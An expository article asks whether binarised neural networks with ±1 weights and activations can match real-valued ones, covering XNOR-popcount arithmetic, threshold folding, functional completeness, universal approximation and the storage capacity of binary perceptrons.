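# Whether binarised neural networks can match real-valued accuracy, and why it was believed that they cannot

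## What is a binarised neural network, and what would count as matching?

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number (its weight), adds up the products and passes a result (its activation) to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. In an ordinary network, the weights and activations are floating-point numbers of 16 or 32 bits. People who compare number formats call such a network real-valued or full-precision. A binarised neural network restricts both weights and activations to two values, +1 and −1, at least in its main layers.

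Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, introduced a way to train such networks and came close to the best results of ordinary networks on three small image tests. They wanted to reduce the memory and computation a network needs. A weight of +1 or −1 fits in one bit, and multiplying two such numbers needs no multiplier circuit. This matters most where memory and power are scarce. For example, Ren, Meyer and Zamani (2026), in *DBNN*, designed a binarised network for brain implants that sorts the electrical spikes of nerve cells, using an estimated 122 billionths of a watt. The standing objection to binarisation is that it reduces accuracy, and how far that is true depends a good deal on what the objection means.

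### One neuron, computed two ways

A binarised neuron has a list x of n inputs and a list w of n weights, where every entry is +1 or −1. Its weighted sum is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. George Constantinides (2019), in *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*, defines the neuron's output as +1 if w·x ≥ c and −1 otherwise, where c is the neuron's threshold. When c = 0, the output is the sign of the sum, with zero counted as positive.

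Here is a neuron with eight inputs. The upper rows show the sum using ordinary multiplication. The lower rows show the same calculation with +1 stored as the bit 1, −1 stored as the bit 0, and multiplication replaced by XNOR, a logic operation that gives 1 when two bits are equal and 0 when they differ.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
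| Weight w | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Input x | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Product | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| w as a bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| x as a bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| XNOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The products add up to 2. The XNOR row contains five ones, so weight and input agree in five places and disagree in three. Each agreement contributes +1 to the weighted sum and each disagreement −1, which gives the general rule

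w·x = 2 × agreements − n,

and here 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, as before. Nothing is approximate about this. The hardware never has to form the products at all, because counting the ones (engineers call the operation popcount) carries the same information. The hidden neurons in the second layer of the spike sorter by Ren and colleagues have 256 inputs each, and the circuit computes twice the count minus 256.

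The size of the saving depends on the machine. *FINN* (Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) ran binarised networks on FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure. Summing 128 inputs took 376 of the chip's small logic tables when done by counting bits, and 759 when done by adding signed numbers. On an ordinary processor, which handles 64 bits in one step, *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) measured a 58-fold speed-up for one convolution, the operation that applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. That figure excludes time spent on memory.

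The neuron is also coarse. Changing one input moves the sum by 2, so an eight-input neuron has only nine possible sums, from −8 to 8 in steps of 2. With the weights fixed, varying c produces only ten different behaviours, including two that ignore the input (always +1 and always −1).

### Where the threshold comes from

In practice the designer does not choose c. It comes out of batch normalisation, a step that steadies training by putting each neuron's sums on a common scale. For a weighted sum s, batch normalisation subtracts the mean μ of that neuron's sums, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The sign function comes next, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

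γ(s − μ)/σ + β ≥ 0.

After training, μ, σ, γ and β are constants. If γ is positive, rearranging gives s ≥ μ − βσ/γ, which is the neuron's definition with c = μ − βσ/γ. Since c can be computed in advance, the neuron only needs to compare s with c.

Suppose the eight-input neuron above has μ = 1, σ = 2.8, γ = 0.7 and β = −0.5. Normalising its sum of 2 gives 0.7 × (2 − 1)/2.8 − 0.5 = −0.25, which is negative, so the output is −1. The folded threshold is c = 1 + 0.5 × 2.8/0.7 = 3, and the sum of 2 is below it, so the output is again −1. In terms of bits, an output of +1 requires at least (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 agreements, which means six, and there are only five. Since the sum is always even, c = 3 and c = 4 give the same outputs, so the threshold can be rounded to a suitable whole number without changing the neuron's behaviour.

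If γ is negative, the inequality reverses and the neuron outputs +1 when s is small enough. In *How to train accurate BNNs for embedded systems?*, de Putter and Corporaal (2022) show that reversing the sign of every weight restores the "≥". They also explain that batch normalisation is folded forward into the threshold because weights limited to +1 or −1 cannot absorb the correction, whereas in a real-valued network engineers usually fold it into the weights of the layer before. Umuroglu and colleagues found that the comparison used six logic tables on their chip, while normalising and then taking the sign used 40 tables, 55 storage bits and two multiplier blocks.

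So a binarised neuron contains one number that is neither +1 nor −1, but this constant can also be built from one-bit parts. *PiC-BNN* (Harary, Sharoni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from extra one-bit memory cells. For example, twelve cells that always match add 12 to the sum.

The folding works only if the sign function directly follows the normalisation. Many later designs add a shortcut, a connection that carries real-valued numbers around each binary layer and adds them to its output. The network then needs the normalised number, not just its sign, so some real-valued arithmetic remains in the finished network.

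### Neighbouring formats, and the layers that stay precise

A binary-weight network is a close relative of a binarised one. Its weights are +1 or −1, usually multiplied by a scale shared across a group of weights, but its activations keep a higher precision. Rastegari and colleagues showed that the best such approximation to a group of real weights uses the sign of each weight and the average of their absolute values as the scale. Because the activations aren't binary, the sums still need additions and subtractions of real numbers, so the network saves memory but loses most of the computational saving from XNOR operations. In Rastegari and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, kept its accuracy with binary weights but lost a good deal of it when they binarised the activations as well.

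Ternary networks, such as those in *Ternary weight networks* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2016), allow weights of +1, 0 and −1. A zero weight leaves an input out of a neuron's sum, which no single binary weight can do. A three-by-three filter has 2⁹ = 512 possible settings with binary weights and 3⁹ = 19,683 with ternary ones. Ternary weights take more storage, normally two bits each, although three values carry only about 1.58 bits of information.

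Networks described as binarised are rarely binary throughout. The pixels of a photograph are 8-bit numbers. Courbariaux and colleagues gave their first layer binary weights and handled the pixels one bit position at a time, multiplying the eight partial sums by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 before adding them. The last layer has to produce a score for each possible label so that the network can pick the highest, and scores of +1 and −1 would tie constantly. Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, still binarised the weights of the first and last layers, but most others have not. Rastegari and colleagues left both layers unbinarised because binarising them saves little time. A colour image, for instance, has only three input channels. Vorabbi, Maltoni and Santi (2023), in *Input Layer Binarization with Bit-Plane Encoding*, give another reason, which is that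 binarising the first layer usually causes a large loss of accuracy. *BD-Net* (2025) still keeps both layers in full precision in every network it compares.

Harary and colleagues say that these exceptions make the definition of a binarised network "somewhat ambiguous". Their own chip has no such exceptions. It runs the binary output layer 33 times, each time with a different tolerance for mismatched bits, and takes a majority vote. It reached 95.2% on handwritten digits, the same as the software version, and 93.5% on hand gestures, compared with 99% for the software. A fully binary network is therefore possible, at least on small problems, but most published accuracies come from networks with some higher-precision layers, and any estimate of the resources those networks use has to include these layers.

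### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from image classification. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. ImageNet, in the 2012 version that most papers use, has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Some papers also report top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring. MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, is much easier, and researchers use it mainly for hardware demonstrations and quick comparisons.

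ImageNet is still the usual benchmark for binarised networks, although it is no longer a frontier test for ordinary ones. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the ImageNet classification contest ended after 2017, when the winner's top-5 error was 2.25%.

### Three things "match" can mean

A binarised network matches a real-valued one in function if it always produces the same output given the same input. The general question is whether every real-valued network has a binarised counterpart, of any size and wiring, that does this. The question makes sense because real-valued networks on a computer also take in and give out a finite number of bits, so each is a vast table from bit strings to bit strings. A proof can settle the question without training or test images, but it need not show how large the counterpart is or how to find it.

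A same-layout match means that a binarised network is as accurate as a real-valued network with the same number of layers, widths and wiring. The researcher changes only the number format, trains both networks and compares their scores. The two can make mistakes on different images and still have the same top-1 accuracy. This comparison is convenient and isolates the effect of the format, but it puts the binarised network at a disadvantage because it stores each weight in one bit instead of 32, and so has to do the same job with about a thirty-second of the storage.

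A same-resource comparison removes that handicap by letting the binarised network grow until it uses as much memory, or as much computation, as the real-valued network. A binarised network that matches a real-valued one of the same layout also does well by this standard, because it uses less memory and computation. But a binarised network can be much less accurate at the same layout and still be more accurate when enlarged to use the same resources.

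Whether a binarised network counts as matching a real-valued one can depend on whether the two must have the same layout. Umuroglu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on MNIST, using three hidden layers at several widths. With 256 neurons per layer, the real-valued network got 1.78% of the digits wrong and the binarised one 4.17%. Widening the binarised network to 1,024 neurons per layer cut its error to 1.60%, lower than that of the smaller real-valued network, but raised its parameter count from 335,000 to 2.9 million.

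Whether the binarised network saves memory depends on the precision of the real-valued one. At one bit each, the binarised parameters take up about 2.9 million bits (slightly more in practice, since thresholds need several bits). The real-valued parameters take up 10.7 million bits at 32-bit precision and 5.4 million at 16-bit. But Umuroglu and colleagues thought the real-valued network would probably have worked almost as well with 8-bit numbers, which would take up only 2.7 million bits and remove the binarised network's memory advantage. The binarised network could still be faster. It is wider and needs nearly nine times as many operations, but they estimated that their target chip could do sixteen times as many binary operations per second as 8-bit ones. MNIST is too easy to show whether binarised networks can match real-valued ones on larger tasks, but memory and computation can be compared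 in the same way there.

### The challenge of 2019

Constantinides reported a general view that binarised networks are efficient but cannot always reach the accuracy that a classification task requires. He countered with a proof that they are functionally complete, meaning that their neurons can be combined to compute any Boolean function (a rule that turns a string of bits into a single bit). He therefore attributed the shortfall to the practice of choosing a network's layout first and binarising it afterwards, rather than to a limit on what binarised networks can express.

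The view he was challenging is still held. In 2022, de Putter and Corporaal wrote that binarisation "inescapably causes severe accuracy loss", and *SURGE* (2026), which proposes a new training method, still starts from a "non-negligible performance gap". The proof does not contradict these statements, because it is about matching in function, while the reported losses come mostly from networks whose layout was designed for real numbers. His challenge holds for accuracy only if binarised networks with layouts designed for binary values can recover what the standard ones lose, at a practical size and with weights that training can find.

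## Which functions can a binarised network compute?

With enough neurons and a free choice of wiring, a binarised network can compute any function from a fixed number of input bits to a fixed number of output bits. Constantinides gives a short proof in *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*. He shows that a single neuron can act as an AND, OR or NOT gate, and every Boolean function can be built by combining those gates.

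### Three gates

If +1 means true and −1 means false, a neuron with weights (+1, +1) computes AND when its threshold is 2 and OR when its threshold is 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | AND (sum ≥ 2) | OR (sum ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A neuron can compute NOT with a single input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of +1. An input of +1 gives a sum of −1, which is below the threshold, so the output is −1. An input of −1 gives a sum of +1, which equals the threshold, so the output is +1.

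Any other Boolean function can be built from its truth table. Each row where the output is true becomes an AND of all the inputs, with a NOT in front of every input that is false in that row. An OR then joins these ANDs. If the output is never true, x₁ AND NOT x₁ gives the constant false. A function with several output bits can be computed with one such circuit for each bit.

A single neuron can compute fourteen of the sixteen functions of two inputs. Eight of these are AND and OR with some choice of inputs negated, and the signs of the weights determine which inputs are negated. Two are constants, which come from thresholds that the sum always reaches or never reaches. Four depend on one input only, so a one-input neuron computes them. The other two functions need more than one neuron. They are XOR, which is true when its inputs differ, and its negation.

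No single neuron can compute XOR, whether its weights are binary or real-valued. To compute XOR, its weighted sum would have to reach the threshold c for the inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) and stay below c for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The first two sums are negatives of each other, so both can reach c only if c is at most 0. The other two sums are also negatives of each other, so both can stay below c only if c is greater than 0, and no threshold satisfies both conditions.

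Three neurons are enough to compute XOR, though. The first computes OR, the second computes NAND (the negation of AND) with weights (−1, −1) and threshold 0, and the third computes the AND of their outputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR | −x₁ − x₂ | NAND | OR + NAND | Output (sum ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
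| −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

NAND is functionally complete by itself, so strictly speaking one kind of neuron would do for everything.

### What follows for real-valued networks

A real-valued network running on a chip is already a circuit of gates. As Constantinides describes, designers first replace real numbers with a finite format such as 32-bit floating point, which changes the function slightly. A design tool then translates every arithmetic operation into gates without changing the function further. His example is a small network of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 4-bit arithmetic, it becomes a large, irregular circuit of gates with one or two inputs each.

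Replacing every gate with its neuron (or with three neurons, for an XOR) gives a binarised network with the same output bits as the original for every possible input, rounding errors included. So a binarised network that computes the same function always exists, but it is laid out like an arithmetic circuit and looks nothing like the original network.

Constantinides also says that for any Boolean function, there is a real-valued network that implements it once quantised. The way to find this network is to build the binarised network first, then treat its weights as the real numbers +1.0 and −1.0, keep the thresholds, and replace each neuron's hard step with a smooth curve g(w·x − c), where g(z) = 2/(1 + e^(−z)) − 1. Quantising the result gives back the binarised network, but before quantisation it may approximate the function poorly. For example, its AND neuron outputs g(0) = 0 when both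 inputs are true, and about −0.76 when only one is.

This argument starts from the function and works back to a real-valued network, so it doesn't show that binarising a trained real-valued network preserves what it computes. *Bitwise Neural Networks* (Kim and Smaragdis, 2015) gives an example with only two inputs. A real-valued neuron that fires when −0.1x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 > 0 copies x₂. Keeping only the signs of the weights leaves −x₁ + x₂. This sum is 0 for both (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so no threshold can produce the correct outputs, which are +1 for the first and −1 for the second.

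Much finer formats have the same problem. Park, Park and Hwang (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, construct a ReLU network that outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, and −1 when they are all −1. Many of its weights are a quarter or a half of the smallest step in the number format. Rounding turns the quarter steps into 0 and the half steps into whole steps, which swaps the two outputs. Retraining after quantisation may repair this damage, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

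The theorem settles only the question of generality, but Constantinides also wants functions that carry over from training examples to new ones, require little computation and are easy to learn.

### A neuron cannot ignore an input

Building a network out of two-input gates also requires control over the wiring. An AND of x₁ and x₂ must receive only those two signals. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and a weight restricted to +1 or −1 can't exclude any of them.

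A binarised neuron depends either on all of its inputs or on none of them. Suppose it outputs +1 when at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights, where k is between 1 and n. Then any one input determines the output when exactly k − 1 of the others agree with their weights.

Three-bit parity is true when an odd number of the three bits are true. It can be computed with two XORs, the first combining x₁ and x₂ and the second combining that result with x₃. This requires x₃ to reach the second XOR without affecting the first. If each neuron's inputs can be chosen freely, a chain of one-input neurons can carry x₃ forward unchanged. In a fully connected layout, every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, so x₃ can't be carried separately in this way.

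One remedy is to allow missing connections. Kim and Smaragdis make a chosen share of the weights inactive, in effect setting them to zero, so that a single neuron can copy x₂. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about imitating logic gates. Weights of equal size can use their signs to take each input directly or negated, as a gate does, but the number of nonzero weights also matters.

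Another remedy is to supply every signal twice. Weights of +1 and −1 on the two copies cancel the signal, while equal weights double it. If the thresholds are also doubled, a fully connected network can imitate any pattern of connections.

### One hidden neuron for each accepted pattern

One construction needs neither remedy and works in an ordinary fully connected network with one hidden layer. For a function of n inputs, the hidden layer has one neuron for each input pattern a that makes the function true. That neuron's weights are a, and its threshold is n. If the input is a, every product of weight and input is +1 and the sum is n. Each mismatch lowers the sum by 2, so any other input gives n − 2 or less, and the neuron fires only for a.

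The output neuron computes the OR of these m detectors. At most one detector outputs +1 at a time, so their outputs add up to −m if none does and 2 − m if one does. The output neuron therefore has weights of +1 and a threshold of 2 − m.

Three-bit parity accepts four patterns: the three with a single true bit and the one with all three bits true. The table shows each detector's weighted sum for all eight inputs, with the detector's weights at the top of its column. A detector outputs +1 only when its sum is 3.

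| Input | (+1, −1, −1) | (−1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, +1) | Sum of the four outputs | Parity (sum ≥ −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | **3** | −2 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | **3** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | **3** | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
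| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | **3** | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

For parity, the number of detectors doubles with each extra input bit. No Boolean function needs more detectors than half the number of possible inputs, because the network can detect the rejected patterns instead if there are fewer of them. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses this trick to prove that 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden neurons are enough for any Boolean function of n bits.

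Yayla, Günzel and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation Theorems of Fully Connected Binarized Neural Networks*, use the same detectors to produce real-valued outputs. They put one detector in the hidden layer for each of the N = 2ⁿ possible inputs and give the output neuron real weights v₁, …, v_N. When the j-th input arrives, detector j outputs +1 and all the others −1, so the network's output is 2vⱼ − (v₁ + … + v_N). For two or more inputs, some choice of weights makes this equal to any desired list of values f₁, …, f_N. Solving the equations gives vⱼ = ½(fⱼ − F/(N − 2)), where F is the sum of all the desired values. (With one input N − 2 is zero, and they add a third neuron.)

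The output weights can also be binary if the network may multiply its final result by one shared number. Yayla and colleagues approximate the real weights by fractions with a common denominator q. They then replace a hidden neuron whose output weight is 3/q with three copies, each with an output weight of +1, and the network divides the final sum by q.

A network of detectors is a lookup table. Each hidden neuron responds to one input and gives no information about similar ones, so whoever builds the network must already know the right answer for every possible input. An existence proof can assume those answers are known, but learning to recognise images from examples is a very different task.

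### The idea in 1943

The pattern detector dates from the beginning of neural network theory. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described nerve cells as devices that either fire or stay silent, so their activations were already binary. Each neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs are active. They proved that nets of these neurons can compute any expression built from "or", "and" and "and not", with time delays where needed. They then designed a net to reproduce a chosen behaviour, an illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin briefly.

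They also pointed out that for almost any pattern of firing and silence, one can build a single neuron that fires for that pattern alone. The cells that should be firing excite it, and it fires only if all of them are active. The cells that should be silent inhibit it.

The one exception is the pattern in which every cell is silent, because a neuron in their model fires only if it receives some excitation. For the same reason, their nets can't compute a function that is true when all its inputs are false, such as NOT. Binarised networks avoid this exception because they represent false by −1. A weight of −1 turns a false input into a contribution of +1, so a neuron can output true even when all its inputs are false.

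The two models are otherwise close. McCulloch and Pitts showed that their nets could realise the same expressions, perhaps with different delays, if an inhibitory input only raised the threshold by one. In that version, excitatory connections have a weight of +1, inhibitory connections −1 and missing connections 0, although a cell could also connect to the same neuron several times, giving a larger weight.

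The expressive power of binary neurons was already known when Constantinides published his theorem in 2019. Four years earlier, Kim and Smaragdis had credited McCulloch and Pitts with the result that one hidden layer is enough to compute any Boolean function. Constantinides proved the result for the exact neuron used in binarised hardware and used it to question how engineers choose a network's layout.

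### Why the thresholds matter

In all these constructions, the thresholds can be chosen freely. Suppose instead that every threshold is 0 and every neuron has an odd number of inputs. A sum of an odd number of +1s and −1s can't be 0, so flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the sum and therefore the output. A function with this property, f(−x) = −f(x), is called odd.

Any network made of odd neurons is itself odd, so reversing the sign of every input reverses its output. It can't compute AND, for example, because AND is false for both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Only 4 of the 16 two-input Boolean functions are odd (each input and its negation), and only 16 of the 256 three-input functions are.

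Three-bit parity is one of those 16, and three neurons with zero thresholds can compute it. Neuron A has weights (−1, −1, −1), neuron B has weights (+1, +1, −1), and the output neuron adds A, B and x₃. For the input (+1, −1, −1), A and B each have a sum of 1, so both output +1. The final sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the network outputs +1, which is correct because one bit is true. This network uses two fewer neurons than the detector network, but x₃ has to bypass the hidden layer. If the wiring is unrestricted, such neurons can compute every odd function, because they can compute three-input majority and NOT, which together generate all odd functions.

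The restriction disappears when neurons have an even number of inputs. The weighted sum can then be 0, which counts as positive, and this breaks the symmetry. The NAND neuron above has threshold 0, and every Boolean function can be built from NANDs. With an odd number of inputs, a threshold of −1 also breaks the symmetry. A three-input neuron with weights of +1 then outputs +1 whenever at least one input is true, so it computes OR. Kim and Smaragdis add a bias of +1 or −1 to each neuron's weighted sum before taking the sign, so a bias of +1 is the same as a threshold of −1. With two inputs and weights of +1, a bias of +1 gives OR and a bias of −1 gives AND.

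In practice the thresholds come from batch normalisation and are rarely all zero. A designer who removes batch normalisation to save hardware needs to check whether another part of the network provides nonzero thresholds.

### Inputs that are not binary

The results so far assume that every input is +1 or −1. A photograph can meet that condition if each of a pixel's eight bits is a separate input. Many binarised networks take each pixel as a number instead, and then one hidden layer of binary-weight neurons is no longer enough.

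Yayla and colleagues prove this with two real inputs, each between −1 and 1. Their target function is a smooth ridge that equals 1 wherever x₁ = 0 and falls to 0 before x₁ reaches ±1. The target is 1 at the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), and 0 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Whichever signs a hidden neuron's two ±1 weights have, its weighted sums at the first two points are 1 and −1, in either order, and so are its sums at the last two. Its outputs at the first two points therefore add up to the same total as its outputs at the last two.

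The network's final output is a weighted sum of the hidden outputs, so it also has the same total over both pairs of points. But the target adds up to 2 over the first pair and to 0 over the second. The errors at the four points must together make up this difference, so at least one of them is ½ or more, however many neurons the hidden layer has.

The binary weights are responsible for the failure in this counterexample. With two inputs and weights of ±1, every neuron divides the plane along a diagonal line, and changing the threshold shifts the line without changing its angle. With real weights, the line can have any angle, and by the classical universal approximation theorem one hidden layer of real-weight neurons can approximate any continuous function on such a region as closely as desired. The counterexample also works when each input can only be −1, 0 or 1.

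A second hidden layer solves the problem. The first layer divides the input region into small slanted cells with many parallel cuts in each of several directions. Each cell produces its own pattern of +1s and −1s, so the second layer can have one pattern detector per cell, and the output layer assigns the right value to each. Yayla and colleagues prove that this works for any Lipschitz-continuous function, meaning one whose value changes by at most a fixed amount λ per unit of distance. Cells less than ε/λ across keep the error below ε. The first layer's thresholds have to be real numbers because they determine where the cuts go.

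Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that one-bit weights cannot approximate every continuous function and that three values per weight (1.58 bits) is the minimum. Zhang's networks are different because they have ReLU activations, but the counterexample belongs to the same family of ridges. For one setting of its constant, it is exactly the ridge that Yayla and colleagues used, which two hidden layers can approximate.

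Zhang's proof assumes that the network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, but a nonzero bias or threshold can make this false. A related limit does hold for ReLU networks whose weights and biases are all whole numbers. Whole-number inputs then give whole-number outputs, so the network can't approximate a function that equals ½ at a whole-number input. Multiplying the output by one shared scale factor removes this limit. Zhang's argument therefore doesn't show that binarised networks with free thresholds and an output scale are limited in what they can approximate.

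The choice of activation function can also limit which functions a network can compute, as Park and colleagues show for binary-weight networks with multi-bit activations. Every number in their networks is a multiple of some small step 1/s, up to a maximum size. They ask whether such networks can represent every function whose inputs and outputs are numbers of this kind. The networks cannot do so if, for example, the activation function clips its input to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the result by 5. All of its outputs are then multiples of 5/s. Adding and subtracting them gives only more multiples of 5/s, and the final bias shifts them all by the same amount. The network can therefore output only every fifth number, plus the largest and smallest numbers, because the format clips out-of-range sums to those two values.

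Park and colleagues note that failures like this are easier to find with binary weights than with finer ones. But they also prove that the common activation functions, including ReLU, the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), let binary-weight networks represent every function in formats of five bits or more that include the number 1.

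## How much larger must a binarised network be?

A network of pattern detectors can compute any Boolean function, but with 100 inputs it may need 2⁹⁹ hidden neurons. Binary weights don't account for all of that size, because most functions need enormous networks in any number format. For the rest, the extra size that binary weights require depends on the function and on whether the designer may add layers.

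### Most functions are out of reach for everyone

A network with a fixed layout, fixed thresholds and W binary weights can compute at most 2^W different functions, because its weights have only 2^W possible settings. Letting the thresholds vary adds little. A neuron with 256 inputs has 256 bits in its weights, and its 258 distinguishable thresholds add about eight more.

A Boolean function of n inputs has a truth table with 2ⁿ rows, each true or false, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. A layout that can compute all of them needs about 2ⁿ binary weights or more, which is roughly a million for 20 inputs. The detector network has about 11 million weights for 20 inputs, so it is at most about ten times larger than a network that can compute every such function needs to be.

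Using 32 bits per weight reduces the minimum only to 2ⁿ/32 weights, because W weights then have 2^(32W) possible settings. Those weights still hold 2ⁿ bits in total. Being free to choose the wiring doesn't help much either. Claude Shannon proved in *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) that almost every function of n inputs needs at least about 2ⁿ/n switches when n is large, which is about 10²⁸ switches for 100 inputs.

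But "almost every function" leaves out many functions that people care about. A chain of 99 XORs, or 297 binarised neurons, can compute the parity of 100 bits, for example. Counting arguments show that almost every function is hard to compute, but they don't show that any particular function is hard.

### How much one neuron can memorise

The disadvantage of binary weights is easier to isolate in a single neuron. Suppose we draw p random patterns, give each a random label of +1 or −1, and look for weights that make the neuron output every label with a threshold of 0. The neuron's storage capacity is the largest p for which such weights usually exist, divided by the number of weights N.

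For real weights, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives an exact count. If no N of the patterns are linearly dependent, the neuron can produce

2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1)]

of the 2^p possible labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two weights and four patterns, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 labellings out of 16. In general the neuron can produce exactly half of them when p = 2N, and the transition around that point is sharp. With 1,000 weights, it can store 1,900 random patterns about 99% of the time, but 2,100 only about 1.5% of the time. So the capacity is 2 patterns per weight. Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same figure in the 1980s using methods from statistical physics.

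Binary weights can't fit more than one random label per weight. Each of the 2^N settings of N weights has a 1 in 2^p chance of getting all p random labels right, so the average number of successful settings is 2^(N−p), which is close to zero once p is well above N. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated that the true limit is about 0.83 labels per weight.

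The gap between 0.83 and 1 arises because the average number of successful weight settings is misleading about a typical set of patterns. With 10,000 weights and 9,000 patterns, the average is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, yet a typical set has none. A few unusual sets have so many solutions that they dominate the average. Krauth and Mézard also give a geometric argument that comes close to the right answer. Among real weight vectors of a fixed length, those that store all the patterns make up some fraction f, which shrinks as patterns are added. Only 2^N of these vectors are binary, where N is the number of weights, so binary solutions should run out when f falls to about 1/2^N. This happens at 0.85 patterns per weight, according to Gardner's formula for f.

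Their calculation was not a proof, and a proof took more than thirty years. Physicists call this neuron the Ising perceptron. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proved that its capacity is at least the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that it is at most that value. Each proof relied on a then unproved condition about the maximum of an explicit function. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified both conditions using computer arithmetic with strict bounds on rounding errors. The capacity constant is 0.833079 to six decimal places, whether the patterns consist of +1s and −1s or of random real numbers.

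A random label carries one bit of information, so the capacity can also be compared with the number of bits used to store the weights. A neuron with limited-precision weights cannot store more patterns than one with real weights, so 2 patterns per weight is an upper limit for every format below.

| Weight format | Patterns per weight | Patterns per bit of storage | Weights for 10,000 random labels | Bits for 10,000 random labels |
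|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 3-bit | at most 2 | at most 0.67 | at least 5,000 | at least 15,000 |
| 8-bit | at most 2 | at most 0.25 | at least 5,000 | at least 40,000 |
| 16-bit | at most 2 | at most 0.13 | at least 5,000 | at least 80,000 |
| 32-bit | at most 2 | at most 0.06 | at least 5,000 | at least 160,000 |

On this task, a binary network needs about 2.4 times as many weights as a real-valued one, but it uses less storage than a real-valued network stored at three or more bits per weight. In *On the capacity of neural networks with binary weights*, Kocher and Monasson calculated a slightly higher capacity of 0.92 for the simplest network with two layers of adjustable binary weights. These figures only concern whether good weights exist, and finding them is much harder. Krauth and Mézard cite a simple learning rule for binary weights that reaches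 a capacity of only about 0.1.

Cover's count also limits how many functions a whole network of threshold neurons can compute, even with weights of unlimited precision. Across the network's 2ⁿ inputs, a neuron with k weights and a threshold can behave in at most (2ⁿ)^(k+1) ways. Multiplying these limits over all the neurons gives at most 2^(nW) functions, where W is the number of weights, now including thresholds. A layout that can compute every function therefore needs W to be at least 2ⁿ/n. For 20 inputs this is about 52,000, compared with a million for binary weights. Unlimited precision lowers the minimum by a factor of 20 there, but the minimum still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

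### Building large weights from small ones

A neuron with integer weights is easy to reproduce in a binarised network if the same input can be connected more than once. Suppose a neuron fires when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2. Connecting x₁ three times gives the same sum, x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, using six connections of weight +1.

This neuron outputs true when x₁ is true and at least one of the other inputs is too. A binarised neuron with a single connection to each input can't compute that, because it only checks whether the number of inputs that match their weights reaches a threshold. It can therefore output true for only 0, 1, 5, 11, 15 or 16 of the 16 possible input combinations, whereas this function is true for seven.

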